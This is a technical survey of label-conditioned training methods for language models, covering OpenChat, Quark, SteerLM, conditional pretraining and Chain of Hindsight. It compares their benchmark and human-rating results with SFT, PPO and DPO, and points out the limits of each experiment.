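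So the GPT-3.5 conversations helped, even though nobody asks the finished model for answers like them. They probably taught it what both sources have in common, such as how to keep up a long conversation. It is less clear that the model learned anything from the fact that GPT-3.5's answers were worse. The labelled model trained on more than ten times as many conversations, and the ablation didn't include a model trained first on everything and then on GPT-4's answers, which would have used all the data without labels.

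Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison, testing the Decision Transformer against a model that imitated only the best 10% of the data. On simulated robots, where data was plentiful, the filtered model scored 56.7 on average and the Decision Transformer 56.1. On Atari games, where they used just 1% of a large data set, the filtered model did much worse. It scored 2.5 on Pong, against 106.1 for the Decision Transformer, on a scale where 100 is a professional player. Imitating all of the Pong data without labels scored 85.2, so most of the Decision Transformer's advantage over filtering came from the extra data and a smaller part from the labels. In OpenChat, however, imitating everything without labels did worse than filtering. In both cases, labels are most useful when there is too little good data to train on alone.

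OpenChat's model learned to use its label. When Wang and colleagues gave the finished model the GPT-3.5 template instead of the GPT-4 one, its performance fell substantially. They also found that its internal representations of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 conversations formed separate clusters, while the plain SFT model's representations overlapped. The clusters are weaker evidence, because they may reflect little more than the labels themselves if the conversations included them.

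One experiment tested the effect of data size by keeping 60% to 90% of the conversations from one source at a time and all of those from the other. Performance declined modestly. Cutting GPT-4 data had the larger effect, even though a 40% cut removes about 2,400 conversations from GPT-4 and more than 25,000 from GPT-3.5. The experiment never went below 60%, so it gives little evidence of how the method would work with only a few hundred good examples.

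Fine-tuning for chat can damage other abilities, so Wang and colleagues also tested models on AGIEval, which consists of multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT. OpenChat scored 36.4%, slightly above the 35.0% of Llama 2 before fine-tuning, with gains on five of eight tasks. Three other chat models fine-tuned from Llama 2 scored lower than the base model, with WizardLM at 32.8%, Meta's Llama 2 Chat at 25.8% and Vicuna at 20.7%. Vicuna's score is about what guessing would achieve, so part of its drop may come from not answering in the required form. Wang and colleagues give no AGIEval score for OpenChat trained without labels, so it is hard to tell whether the labels or something else in the training protected the model.

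These results are all from 2023, for models far weaker than current ones. The main judge was GPT-4, so a label that makes a model write more like GPT-4 may raise its score simply because the judge favours its own style. Wang and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges, and OpenChat still came first among open models of its size. The scores from these judges correlated with GPT-4's at 0.79 and 0.73. This supports the ranking of finished models, but it does not show how much of the 21-point gain from labels would remain under a different judge.

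OpenChat also scored higher than Llama 2 Chat of the same size, which averaged 74.4 after RLHF on about 2.9 million preference comparisons. Much of OpenChat's advantage may come from imitating thousands of GPT-4's answers, so the result doesn't show that labels work better than RLHF.

### A label for the source, not for the answer

OpenChat's data labels every GPT-4 answer as high quality and every GPT-3.5 answer as low quality, however good the answer is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judging quality by source may be too simple, and suggest adjusting the reward to the actual quality of each example.

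OpenChat is closer to copying a stronger model than to learning from feedback. A model conditioned on a rater's verdict can improve on whoever wrote the answers, because the verdict identifies the better ones, as in the earlier example with three answers. The label "GPT4" doesn't separate GPT-4's better answers from its worse ones, so at best the model becomes as good as GPT-4 typically was in those conversations. A developer whose own model is already the strongest available has no better source to name in the label.

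The label also doesn't isolate quality. Each conversation in ShareGPT comes from one source, so the data rarely includes both a GPT-4 answer and a GPT-3.5 answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 users may also have asked different things. The model can therefore learn to associate "GPT4" with any difference between the two groups of answers, including length and tone. Because each label covers a whole conversation, it doesn't identify the good passages in a mediocre one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a related problem, joining good stretches from different episodes, the central limitation of the Decision Transformer.

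OpenChat shows that a label of a few words is enough to keep two kinds of training data separate within one model. Its developers trained on a large amount of second-rate text and still got answers that were first-rate for the time, whereas plain SFT on the same text produced a much worse model. Any method that trains on labelled bad answers depends on this separation. OpenChat's experiments do not test whether a model can also learn from judgements of individual answers.

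### Later releases

The OpenChat project kept C-RLFT but changed the labels. OpenChat 3.5, a model with 7 billion parameters from November 2023, was trained on ShareGPT and other public data sets, including some for mathematics and programming. According to OpenChat, the default label is "GPT4 Correct", and programming requests can use "Code" instead. An update in January 2024 included a "Math Correct" label for mathematical problems. These labels select a type of task as well as a level of quality. The word "Correct" also suggests that some of them record whether an answer was right, which would bring them closer to feedback. According to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the project's training instructions allow any text as the label, but their example still uses the original pair, GPT4 with a weight of 1 and GPT3 with a weight of 0.1.

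OpenChat 3.5 averaged 61.6 over eight benchmarks, about the same as the 61.5 its developers list for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Its training data was no longer just two sources of different quality, and the release included no ablation, so readers cannot tell from the score how much the labels contributed with this new data.

OpenChat 3.6, released in May 2024, was built on Meta's Llama 3. OpenChat describes its template as the standard Llama 3 template with the role names changed to "GPT4 Correct User" and "GPT4 Correct Assistant", so it kept the quality label. OpenChat 3.6 is the last model in the project's list of releases, and the catalogue's May 2025 copy of the code shows no changes after September 2024. There is little sign that developers of other open models adopted C-RLFT.

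## Graded labels, attribute labels and labels used in pretraining

OpenChat labels each answer by which model wrote it. Quark, SteerLM and conditional pretraining instead label text by its own properties, using scores from a classifier, a rule-based checker or a model trained on human ratings. SteerLM and conditional pretraining both did much better than training on the same text without labels. The evidence that labels beat reward-based tuning is weaker. Quark slightly outperformed PPO, and SteerLM had mixed results against PPO and DPO.

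### Quark: sorting the model's own answers

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used graded labels to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic, less repetitive and more positive or negative in tone. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers a set of prompts, and a reward function scores each answer. The answers join a pool that also holds those from earlier rounds.
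2. The program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into $K$ groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each has its own reward token, from $r_1$ for the worst group to $r_K$ for the best.
3. The model trains on answers from all the groups, each with its group's token in front of it.

The training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^k}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)\Big],$$

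where $D^k$ is the $k$-th group and $p_0$ is the original model. The KL penalty runs in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF, so it mainly punishes the policy for dropping continuations that the original model allowed. After the first round, the model always samples new answers with the top token $r_K$ in its prompt, and it gets the same token when it is in use.

The labels are relative. With five groups, the top token always means the best fifth of the pool, so an answer needs a higher score to get it as better answers are added. Quark also sorts the answers to all prompts together, so a label partly reflects how provocative the prompt was.

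For toxicity, the reward came from Google's Perspective API, a classifier that scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts and sampled 25 continuations for each test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, for prompts like those in training and for story-writing prompts. Perplexity is lower when a larger model assigns the text a higher probability, which suggests more fluent writing. The last column comes from separate models whose task was to continue negative prompts in a positive tone.

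| Model | Toxic, similar prompts | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity, similar prompts | Positive continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 | 0.0% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 | 43.1% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 | 46.6% |

Quark beat PPO on every measure here, though often narrowly. The Perspective API supplied both the training reward and the toxicity scores, so the human ratings are a useful check. On prompts like those in training, raters found Quark's text less toxic in 12% of pairs and PPO's less toxic in 12%, but they preferred Quark's text for fluency by 28% to 18%. On the story prompts, they found Quark's text less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO's in 8%.

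On repetition, Lu and colleagues compared Quark with unlikelihood training, whose loss directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. They did not run PPO on this task. Raters gave ordinary fine-tuning an average of 1.96 for overall quality, Quark 2.77 and unlikelihood training 3.00. Quark and unlikelihood training together scored 3.87, so labels and a direct penalty on bad text can complement each other.

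Repeatedly sampling from the current model made a large difference. The toxic share on validation prompts was 3.5% with the full method and 18.3% when every new answer came from the original GPT-2 instead. Labels alone account for most of the fall from about 52%, and repeated sampling accounts for most of the rest. This is what one would expect if each round multiplies the odds of a good answer. Sampling with a random reward token did about as badly as sampling from the original model, measured by the average toxicity of the worst continuation. The KL penalty mattered much less. Removing it lowered the toxic share from 3.5% to 3.1% and raised perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3.

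Lu and colleagues also trained on the top group alone. Toxicity fell further, to 1.4%, but perplexity rose to 21.9, and the share of distinct word pairs in the output dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfitted to a small set of answers. As with OpenChat, the worse answers seem to have helped mainly as extra examples of ordinary language.

### SteerLM: several scores that a user can set

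*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) replaced the single grade with seven attributes, each scored from 0 to 9. It started from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of 48,800 conversations with human ratings. Each answer's label is a string in the form "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

Dong and colleagues first trained a language model to write this string of ratings for any prompt and answer. They used it to relabel Open Assistant and to label 348,600 conversations from another data set that had no such ratings. They then trained a second model to write answers from the prompt and the string. Finally, the second model wrote new answers under labels with the top quality score, the first model rated them, and the second model was trained further on them. Each new answer was labeled with the rating it received, so an answer written for a 9 but rated 6 was labeled 6 in the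 training data.

The SteerLM paper tested a 43-billion-parameter model on the 80 prompts of Vicuna-bench, with GPT-4 scoring its answers and those of ChatGPT 3.5. SteerLM's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT's. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Open Assistant data with RLHF reached 94.2%, and the version trained with SFT alone reached 93.2%. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers without knowing their source also put SteerLM first. Its estimated chance of beating ChatGPT was 59%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

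The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the method, because SteerLM and the RLHF models it was compared with had different base models and data. SteerLM's answers were also about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. The ablation is more informative, because it keeps the base model fixed. Plain SFT on all of Open Assistant scored 79.7%, and adding the human ratings as labels raised that to 96.2%. Further training on the 3,400 best-rated samples raised it to 98.1%, and replacing the human ratings with predicted ones raised it to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute the last gain to more consistent labels, since some raters are stricter than others. The extra conversations added 1.0 point. The round of self-generated answers added 0.5, far less than repeated sampling added in Quark.

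Users could change the attributes, but the effect was sometimes small. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 moved the average toxicity score from 0.063 to 0.104. The humour setting had a more abrupt effect. At 9 the model told a joke on request, and at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

#### What became of it at NVIDIA

NVIDIA soon applied SteerLM to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (*HelpSteer*, 2023). According to NVIDIA, the resulting chat model scored 7.54 on MT-bench, the highest at the time among commercially usable models trained on open data.

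*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provided a better test by comparing SteerLM with DPO and PPO on the same base model, Llama 3 70B. It also introduced SteerLM 2.0, which explicitly trains the language model to match the distribution of answers that Bayes' rule gives for a label. To estimate each answer's chance of earning that label, SteerLM 2.0 uses a model that predicts numerical ratings.

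For each prompt, SteerLM 2.0 samples ten answers and calculates the share each should have under this target. It then raises the probability of answers whose current share is too low and lowers the rest. If an answer's current share is 0.10, a target share of 0.30 gives it a weight of 0.20, and a target share of 0.02 gives it a weight of -0.08. Ordinary training on labelled text has no negative weights, so SteerLM 2.0 is a step towards reward-based tuning.

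| Method | MT-bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest only on MT-bench, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose among their model checkpoints. On the other three benchmarks, both versions of SteerLM scored slightly below plain SFT, though the gaps on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard were mostly within the margin of error. DPO scored highest on the two benchmarks that depend most on correct answers.

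Labels helped more when the training data was worse. SteerLM raised the MT-bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 when trained on Open Assistant, but by only 0.21 points when trained on a cleaner, mostly synthetic dataset. That fits the formula for one round of conditioning, since labels do little to distinguish answers when nearly all of them are good.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the SFT model and had very high perplexity, but this version differed from NVIDIA's in both the feedback and the training phase.

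The attribute ratings were more successful as rewards. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict five of them, and a version built on NVIDIA's largest model led the RewardBench ranking of reward models in June 2024. For repeated DPO and PPO, they combined the helpfulness, correctness and coherence ratings into a weighted sum, the kind of single number SteerLM was meant to avoid. NVIDIA offers both versions of SteerLM alongside RLHF in its documentation, but credits RLHF with most of the best chat models.

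### Good and bad tokens during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the labels from the start of training. Developers of earlier models such as CTRL had also labelled pretraining text, putting codes such as the source at the beginning of each document, as *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes. Korbak and colleagues labelled each sentence, or each line of code, and found that this worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

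They used three tasks, each with an automatic scorer in place of human raters. A classifier scored toxicity, a detector counted personal information such as names and email addresses, and a style checker counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for the programming language Python. For each task they trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use the scores:

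| Objective | What happens to low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | The model trains on it after a "bad" token; better text follows a "good" token |
| Filtering | Documents with a low average score drop out, and the rest repeat to fill the token budget |
| Unlikelihood | Training lowers the probability of its tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | Its loss counts for less, by a factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the score |
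| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but the weight depends on how far the score exceeds the model's own prediction of it |

Conditional training left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved general ability. When generating text, the model started from the "good" token and could not produce the "bad" one.

#### Less bad text, at a small cost

On the toxicity task, the model's free samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth of the 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. The score was still falling at the end of conditional training. To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues calculated how far each model's distribution was from that of GPT-3, a much larger model. On toxicity and code style, conditional training offered the best trade-off between reducing bad output and staying close to GPT-3. On personal information, no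 other objective beat it on both measures.

Filtering was the strongest alternative and produced the cleanest code, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. The two weighting methods reduced bad output only slightly. Similarly, in OpenChat's ablation, labels helped far more than weights.

Conditional training was slightly better than ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage. On a set of language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, it came closer to ordinary pretraining than the other methods did. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated code works, it did worse than ordinary pretraining and no better than filtering or the weighting methods. Its samples were also somewhat less varied.

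#### Adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues then had InstructGPT write prompts designed to draw out bad text. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four of the more successful prompts so far, and it wrote 20 new ones. Averaged over all the prompts, conditional training led to up to ten times less bad output than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. Every model's output kept getting worse as the rounds continued, with no clear plateau.

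The results for the most effective single prompts are less reassuring than the averages. For toxicity, the best attack on the ordinary model scored 0.96 and the best on the conditional model scored 0.16. For personal information, the conditional model did worse, at 0.058 against 0.036. The prompt that produced the higher score was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model presumably continued even though it had started from the "good" token. The conditional model's worst code-style score was also higher, at 0.71 against 0.41, but that score includes violations in the prompt itself.

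#### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues tested whether labels could be added later in training by switching ordinary models to labelled text after 50% or 90% of their training. Neither schedule worked as well as using labels from the start. The average score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. A model with late labels did as badly after one round of attack as the model with labels throughout did after ten.

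Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning good behaviour from the outset is better than unlearning bad behaviour later. But the models with late labels also saw fewer labelled tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage comes from starting earlier or from more feedback. It also provides little evidence about RLHF, because Korbak and colleagues left out their reinforcement learning runs with a KL penalty, whose results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

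### Tagged pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Later studies support the main findings in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but none of them repeats the original comparison at that size. They test safety and general ability separately, and usually change other things besides the labels.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up on harmful output and uses a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in harmful passages and never in safe text. During generation, their search procedure checks how likely the tag is to come next after each candidate continuation and discards the half with the highest probabilities.

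They measured how often models complied with harmful requests after safety tuning followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is known to weaken safety training. The rate was about 8% when the tags were present from pretraining and about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues, but the 8% figure comes from the full recipe, which also includes rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. Those additions alone cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so the early tags probably don't account for the whole gap.

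Filtering did worse here than in the 2023 experiments. Training on only the safest text raised the compliance rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The 2023 experiments mostly measured what a model writes unprompted, where never having seen bad text is a clearer advantage.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether labels improve general ability. A judge model rated documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and the researchers put an overall grade, from "low" to "high", in front of each document. They pretrained a model of 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens, labelling only the mathematics and code. Labels raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7, and its score on GSM8K, a set of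 school mathematics problems, from 35.8 to 50.2. When the researchers continued training from an early checkpoint, models trained with labels needed up to 2.8 times less computation to reach the same score, even counting the computation used to produce the labels.

The gain disappeared when Cui and colleagues used the model without the label, so the model had learned to separate better text from worse rather than simply learning more. Adding labels to the training data of a 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens also improved its mathematics and code. These late labels covered at most about 34 billion tokens, so the experiment does not test labelling throughout pretraining at that scale. Gains in supervised fine-tuning were only about one or two points, which they attributed to the data already being well curated. They did not test for harmful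 output.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, address the weakness that the email prompt exposed. A model without a label has to infer what kind of text it is reading:

$$p(x_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid \text{context}, f)\;p(f \mid \text{context}),$$

where $f$ is a feature such as the source or tone. Whoever writes the context can therefore shift the model's estimate of $f$. A label supplies $f$ directly, but if it is only another token in the same stream, later text can still compete with it. Castillo and colleagues gave their 3-billion-parameter model a separate component for labels, which the text cannot alter. Instead of "good" and "bad", it has 844 features that a user can turn on or off.

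They steered the model towards a concept and then let an attacker add text to the prompt to remove that concept. The model kept 92% of its original concept score. A similar-sized model that learned SteerLM-style labels only in fine-tuning kept 73%, and a stronger open model steered by an instruction in its prompt kept 26%. When the attacker could optimise the model's input directly, the model with pretrained labels kept 81% and two fine-tuned alternatives kept between 33% and 42%. These results don't show how much of the robustness comes from early training, because the new model also has a different architecture. Also, most of the concepts were not about safety.

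The model scored slightly lower on general benchmarks than the fine-tuned comparison model, with 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating their data nearly ten times. The repetition also kept labelling to 5–10% of their computing budget. They estimate that labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining if the data were used only once. Korbak and colleagues had expected labelling to take little computation, because a small classifier can supply a label with only two values.

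## Chain of Hindsight: several answers and their feedback in one sequence

Quark, SteerLM and conditional pretraining all label one piece of text at a time. Chain of Hindsight (CoH) instead puts a better and a worse answer to the same prompt into one training sequence. Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, first published it in February 2023. Human raters preferred the CoH model's answers to those of a model trained on single labels, by a moderate margin. They also preferred the CoH model's answers to those of an RLHF model, but that model seems to have been a weak baseline.

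### From a rated pair to a training sequence

CoH starts from pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. For each pair, the training program picks a template at random and inserts the two answers. In the sky example, the words before the two answers might be "A bad answer is" and "A good answer is".

Liu and colleagues list 24 templates, half beginning with the favourable label and half with the unfavourable one. Some are only for summaries and some only for dialogue, where "you are a helpful assistant" introduces the better reply and "you are an unhelpful assistant" the worse one. In three of the 24, the answers are swapped, so the better one follows the unfavourable label. These are probably misprints, since they would teach the model to give the worse answer when someone asks for a good one.

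The model trains on the sequence with the usual next-token loss, except that the feedback words don't count. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the tokens of the sequence, and let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ belongs to an answer and 0 if it belongs to the prompt or the feedback. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CoH}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i}).$$

Liu and colleagues write this as the logarithm of a product, with each probability multiplied by 0 or 1. Under that formula, a single feedback word would make the product zero and the loss infinite, so they must mean the masked sum. They leave the feedback words out of the loss because training on them makes the model worse at generating answers. The prompt supplies those words, so the model never needs to write them.

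For a sequence with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the feedback phrases $f_1$ and $f_2$ that introduce them, training raises

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x, f_1) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, f_1, y_1, f_2).$$

The first term is the objective of conditional behaviour cloning. CoH adds the second term, in which the model predicts an answer with the other answer and its label in its context.

It is unclear whether both terms count. Liu and colleagues write that the model learns to predict every token outside the feedback, which includes both answers, but also that they average the loss over the last answer. The difference matters because, when the trained model is used, the prompt ends in a word such as "Good" and contains no earlier answer. If only the last answer counts, a two-answer sequence never trains the model for that prompt, because a good answer in first place carries no loss and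 a good answer in last place follows a bad one.

The released code partly solves this problem. By default, its data script seems to make four kinds of sequence: the good answer alone with its label, the bad answer alone with its label, and both answers in either order. The single answers give the model practice with the kind of prompt it will get in use, which in the code's chat setup ends in "An helpful answer:". In the instructions published with the code, Liu and colleagues do not specify which answers count towards the loss, but they describe a simpler variant, trained only on single answers, as "not predicting sequence of outputs". This suggests that the standard version trains on both answers. They also mention changing the data format in March 2023, after the paper first came out, so the published experiments may have used a different mixture.

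### What the other answer can teach

When raters judge pairs, an answer's chance of being labeled "good" is its chance of beating the other answer in the pair. If both answers are drawn independently from the same source, half of all answers win, so by Bayes' rule, conditioning on "good" can at most double an answer's original probability.

The earlier three-answer example had a common, usually poor answer A, a middling B and a rare, usually good C. Suppose now that raters always prefer C to B and B to A, and toss a coin when the two answers are identical. A model that fitted the data perfectly would give these probabilities:

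| Context before the new answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label (original probabilities) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "Good" | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| A as the bad answer, then "Good" | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| B as the bad answer, then "Good" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In practice, people prompt the model with "Good" and nothing before it, and for that prompt CoH and single labels have the same ideal policy. Any advantage CoH has there must therefore come from how a real network generalises from limited data. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that seeing several answers with their feedback teaches a model to identify and correct errors. This is plausible because the model can directly compare two answers to the same prompt, while a model trained on single labels has to infer the difference from separate examples.

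The last two rows show how an earlier answer changes the meaning of the label. After a bad answer, "Good" means "better than that one". Compared with showing no earlier answer, showing B as the bad answer raises C's probability to 0.40, while showing A lowers it to 0.14 because almost any answer is better than A. In this example A is the losing answer in 84% of pairs, so most sequences that start with the bad answer only teach the model to do better than A.

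The two answers in a pair are often similar, especially in the dialogue data, so the model can also take a shortcut and lower its loss by copying words from the first answer into the second. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. They report no experiment without the masking, so it's unclear how much copying it prevents.

Liu and colleagues also mix in ordinary pretraining text from the Pile, a large public collection, to preserve the model's general language ability. Each training step uses 2,048 pretraining examples and 512 feedback examples, and a coefficient of 1.5 sets the relative strength of the two losses. This partly serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF, but it ties the model to a body of text rather than to its own earlier probabilities. They used the same extra loss for all the models they compared with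 CoH.

### Tests against single labels, SFT and RLHF

The training data combined three public sets of human comparisons. The first contained 19,578 comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with the help of web pages. The second was Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) set, which contains pairs of conversations with one marked as preferred. The third, also from OpenAI, contained pairs of summaries. The base models were GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and OPT, and neither had previously been trained on human preferences.

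Liu and colleagues compared CoH with four other ways of training on such data: SFT on the preferred answers only, conditional behaviour cloning (which they call conditional SFT), SFT with an unlikelihood loss on the rejected answers, and RLHF with PPO.

Seventy-five hired English-speaking raters compared the results in pairs. They judged summaries of Reddit posts on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and dialogue on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons each side won, and the rest were ties.

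| Opponent | Summaries: CoH won | Summaries: opponent won | Dialogue: CoH won | Dialogue: opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| SFT | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The comparison with conditional SFT is the most useful for judging the method, because both models learn from labeled good and bad answers. CoH led by 12.7 points on summaries and 14.7 on dialogue, which is a win rate of about 57% on both tasks if ties count as half a win. This is decent evidence that putting the two answers in one sequence helps, but Liu and colleagues do not report the number of comparisons or any confidence intervals. CoH also used many phrasings of its feedback, and it's unclear whether conditional SFT did too.

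CoH's result against RLHF looks just as good, with leads of 14.5 and 13.5 points, but the RLHF model may have been weak. On summaries, CoH's lead over RLHF was almost as large as its 15.8-point lead over plain SFT, which suggests that the reward model and PPO added very little to imitating the preferred answers. This evidence is indirect, since raters' preferences don't have to be consistent across different pairs of models, and on dialogue the RLHF model did look clearly better than SFT. Liu and colleagues built the RLHF model themselves and report tuning it for the best possible results. But PPO is hard to tune, which is one of their own arguments for CoH, and beating one implementation of it doesn't settle how the methods compare. Other researchers have since used CoH as a baseline.

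CoH beat unlikelihood training by a wider margin than it beat the untrained base model. A rejected answer usually contains many correct words and ordinary grammar, and the unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of all of it. Training on labelled answers has no such penalty. Unlikelihood training did much better in the repetition experiment with Quark, where the unwanted behaviour was easier to trace to particular tokens.

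CoH's lead over RLHF also varied by criterion. On summaries, it was 20.3 points for coverage but only 6.9 for accuracy. Longer summaries can cover more, and Liu and colleagues do not report summary lengths or correct for them. In one of their examples, the CoH model's summary has 52 words and the base model's has 16. In dialogue, CoH led by 19.4 points for harmlessness and 7.6 for helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues made the dialogues by taking existing conversations from the HH data and replacing each of the chatbot's replies with one from the model they were testing. The person's next message therefore responds to the old reply, which the rater no longer sees. This method saves money and gives every model the same messages to answer, but it can't show how well a model keeps a live conversation going.

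#### Automatic scores

Liu and colleagues also scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. CoH scored highest, followed by RLHF and then conditional SFT. ROUGE can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words, or a high score to a fluent summary with one crucial error.

The automatic test for dialogue measured how often a model picked out the preferred conversation from an HH pair. CoH again came first and RLHF second. But a model could accurately separate good replies from bad ones and still write mediocre replies, so the human ratings are better evidence for both tasks.

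### Varied wording with the same information

The feedback in these experiments consisted of fixed phrases, so every template conveys the same fact, that one answer is better than the other. No sequence held more than two answers, although the method allows longer chains.

Some templates seem to contain more information than they do. One introduces the better reply with "you are a respectful and unbiased assistant" and the worse reply with the opposite description. Because the program picks templates at random, it can apply these descriptions to two polite replies that differ only in usefulness. The model would then learn that "disrespectful and biased" is another way to say "worse".

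Liu and colleagues tested whether varied wording in the feedback helps by training a second CoH model with two-valued feedback only. According to the results table, raters comparing summaries from the two models chose the model with varied wording 15.1% of the time and the simpler one 10.6% of the time, and called the other 74.3% ties. The accompanying text gives 14.1% and 11.6%, which would make the difference 2.5 points instead of 4.5, but it is small either way. Against RLHF, the simpler model still led by 10.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the full method.

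Chain of Hindsight keeps most of its lead without the varied wording. Varying the wording adds a small gain, possibly because seeing the same judgement in many forms stops the model from depending on one exact phrase. The feedback conveys the same judgement with or without the variation, so the experiment doesn't test whether detailed comments help more than a score.

### Model size, other skills and asking for a better answer

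In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CoH did slightly worse than the SFT baselines with small models, but with larger models it overtook both those baselines and RLHF on summaries. Larger models are generally better at using examples in their context, which would help them compare the two answers. It may also be that conditional policies need larger networks, as Emmons and colleagues argued. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Models of this period were also small by current standards.

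Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J on 22 standard language tasks before and after training to check whether training had damaged its other abilities. The table gives average scores with zero, one and several worked examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-J | SFT | CoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.60 | 40.54 | 40.95 |
| One | 42.53 | 42.53 | 43.14 |
| Several | 39.38 | 39.59 | 39.98 |

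Liu and colleagues conclude that SFT lowered general performance and CoH improved it moderately. The first claim is too strong, since the SFT average fell by only 0.06 points in one setting and rose by 0.21 in another. CoH's gains are also uneven. With no examples in the prompt, about four-fifths of the average improvement came from one task, working out what a pronoun refers to, where the score rose from 36.5 to 42.8. It is safer to conclude that CoH did no visible harm.

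Another experiment compared CoH with copying a stronger model, ChatGPT. Koala is a chat model that a Berkeley team made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. CoH was trained on public preference data, which contains answers from much weaker models. Yet raters judged CoH to be about as good as Koala on questions held out from ShareGPT, while SFT and conditional SFT on the preference data were considerably worse. Training on both kinds of data, with the ShareGPT answers used only as good examples, gave slightly better results than Koala.

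This result is encouraging for CoH because the test questions came from Koala's own source of training data. CoH's advantage over conditional SFT is also much larger here than in the other human ratings. However, OpenChat got good results from single labels by using answers from GPT-4, and this experiment didn't include a model trained with labels on ShareGPT answers of different quality.

One test used the format CoH trains on, in which an answer is followed by a better one. Liu and colleagues asked for a summary, then a better and more accurate one, then a better one again, keeping the previous summaries in the context. The CoH model's ROUGE scores rose with each request. The RLHF model wrote a high-scoring first summary but failed to improve it when asked.

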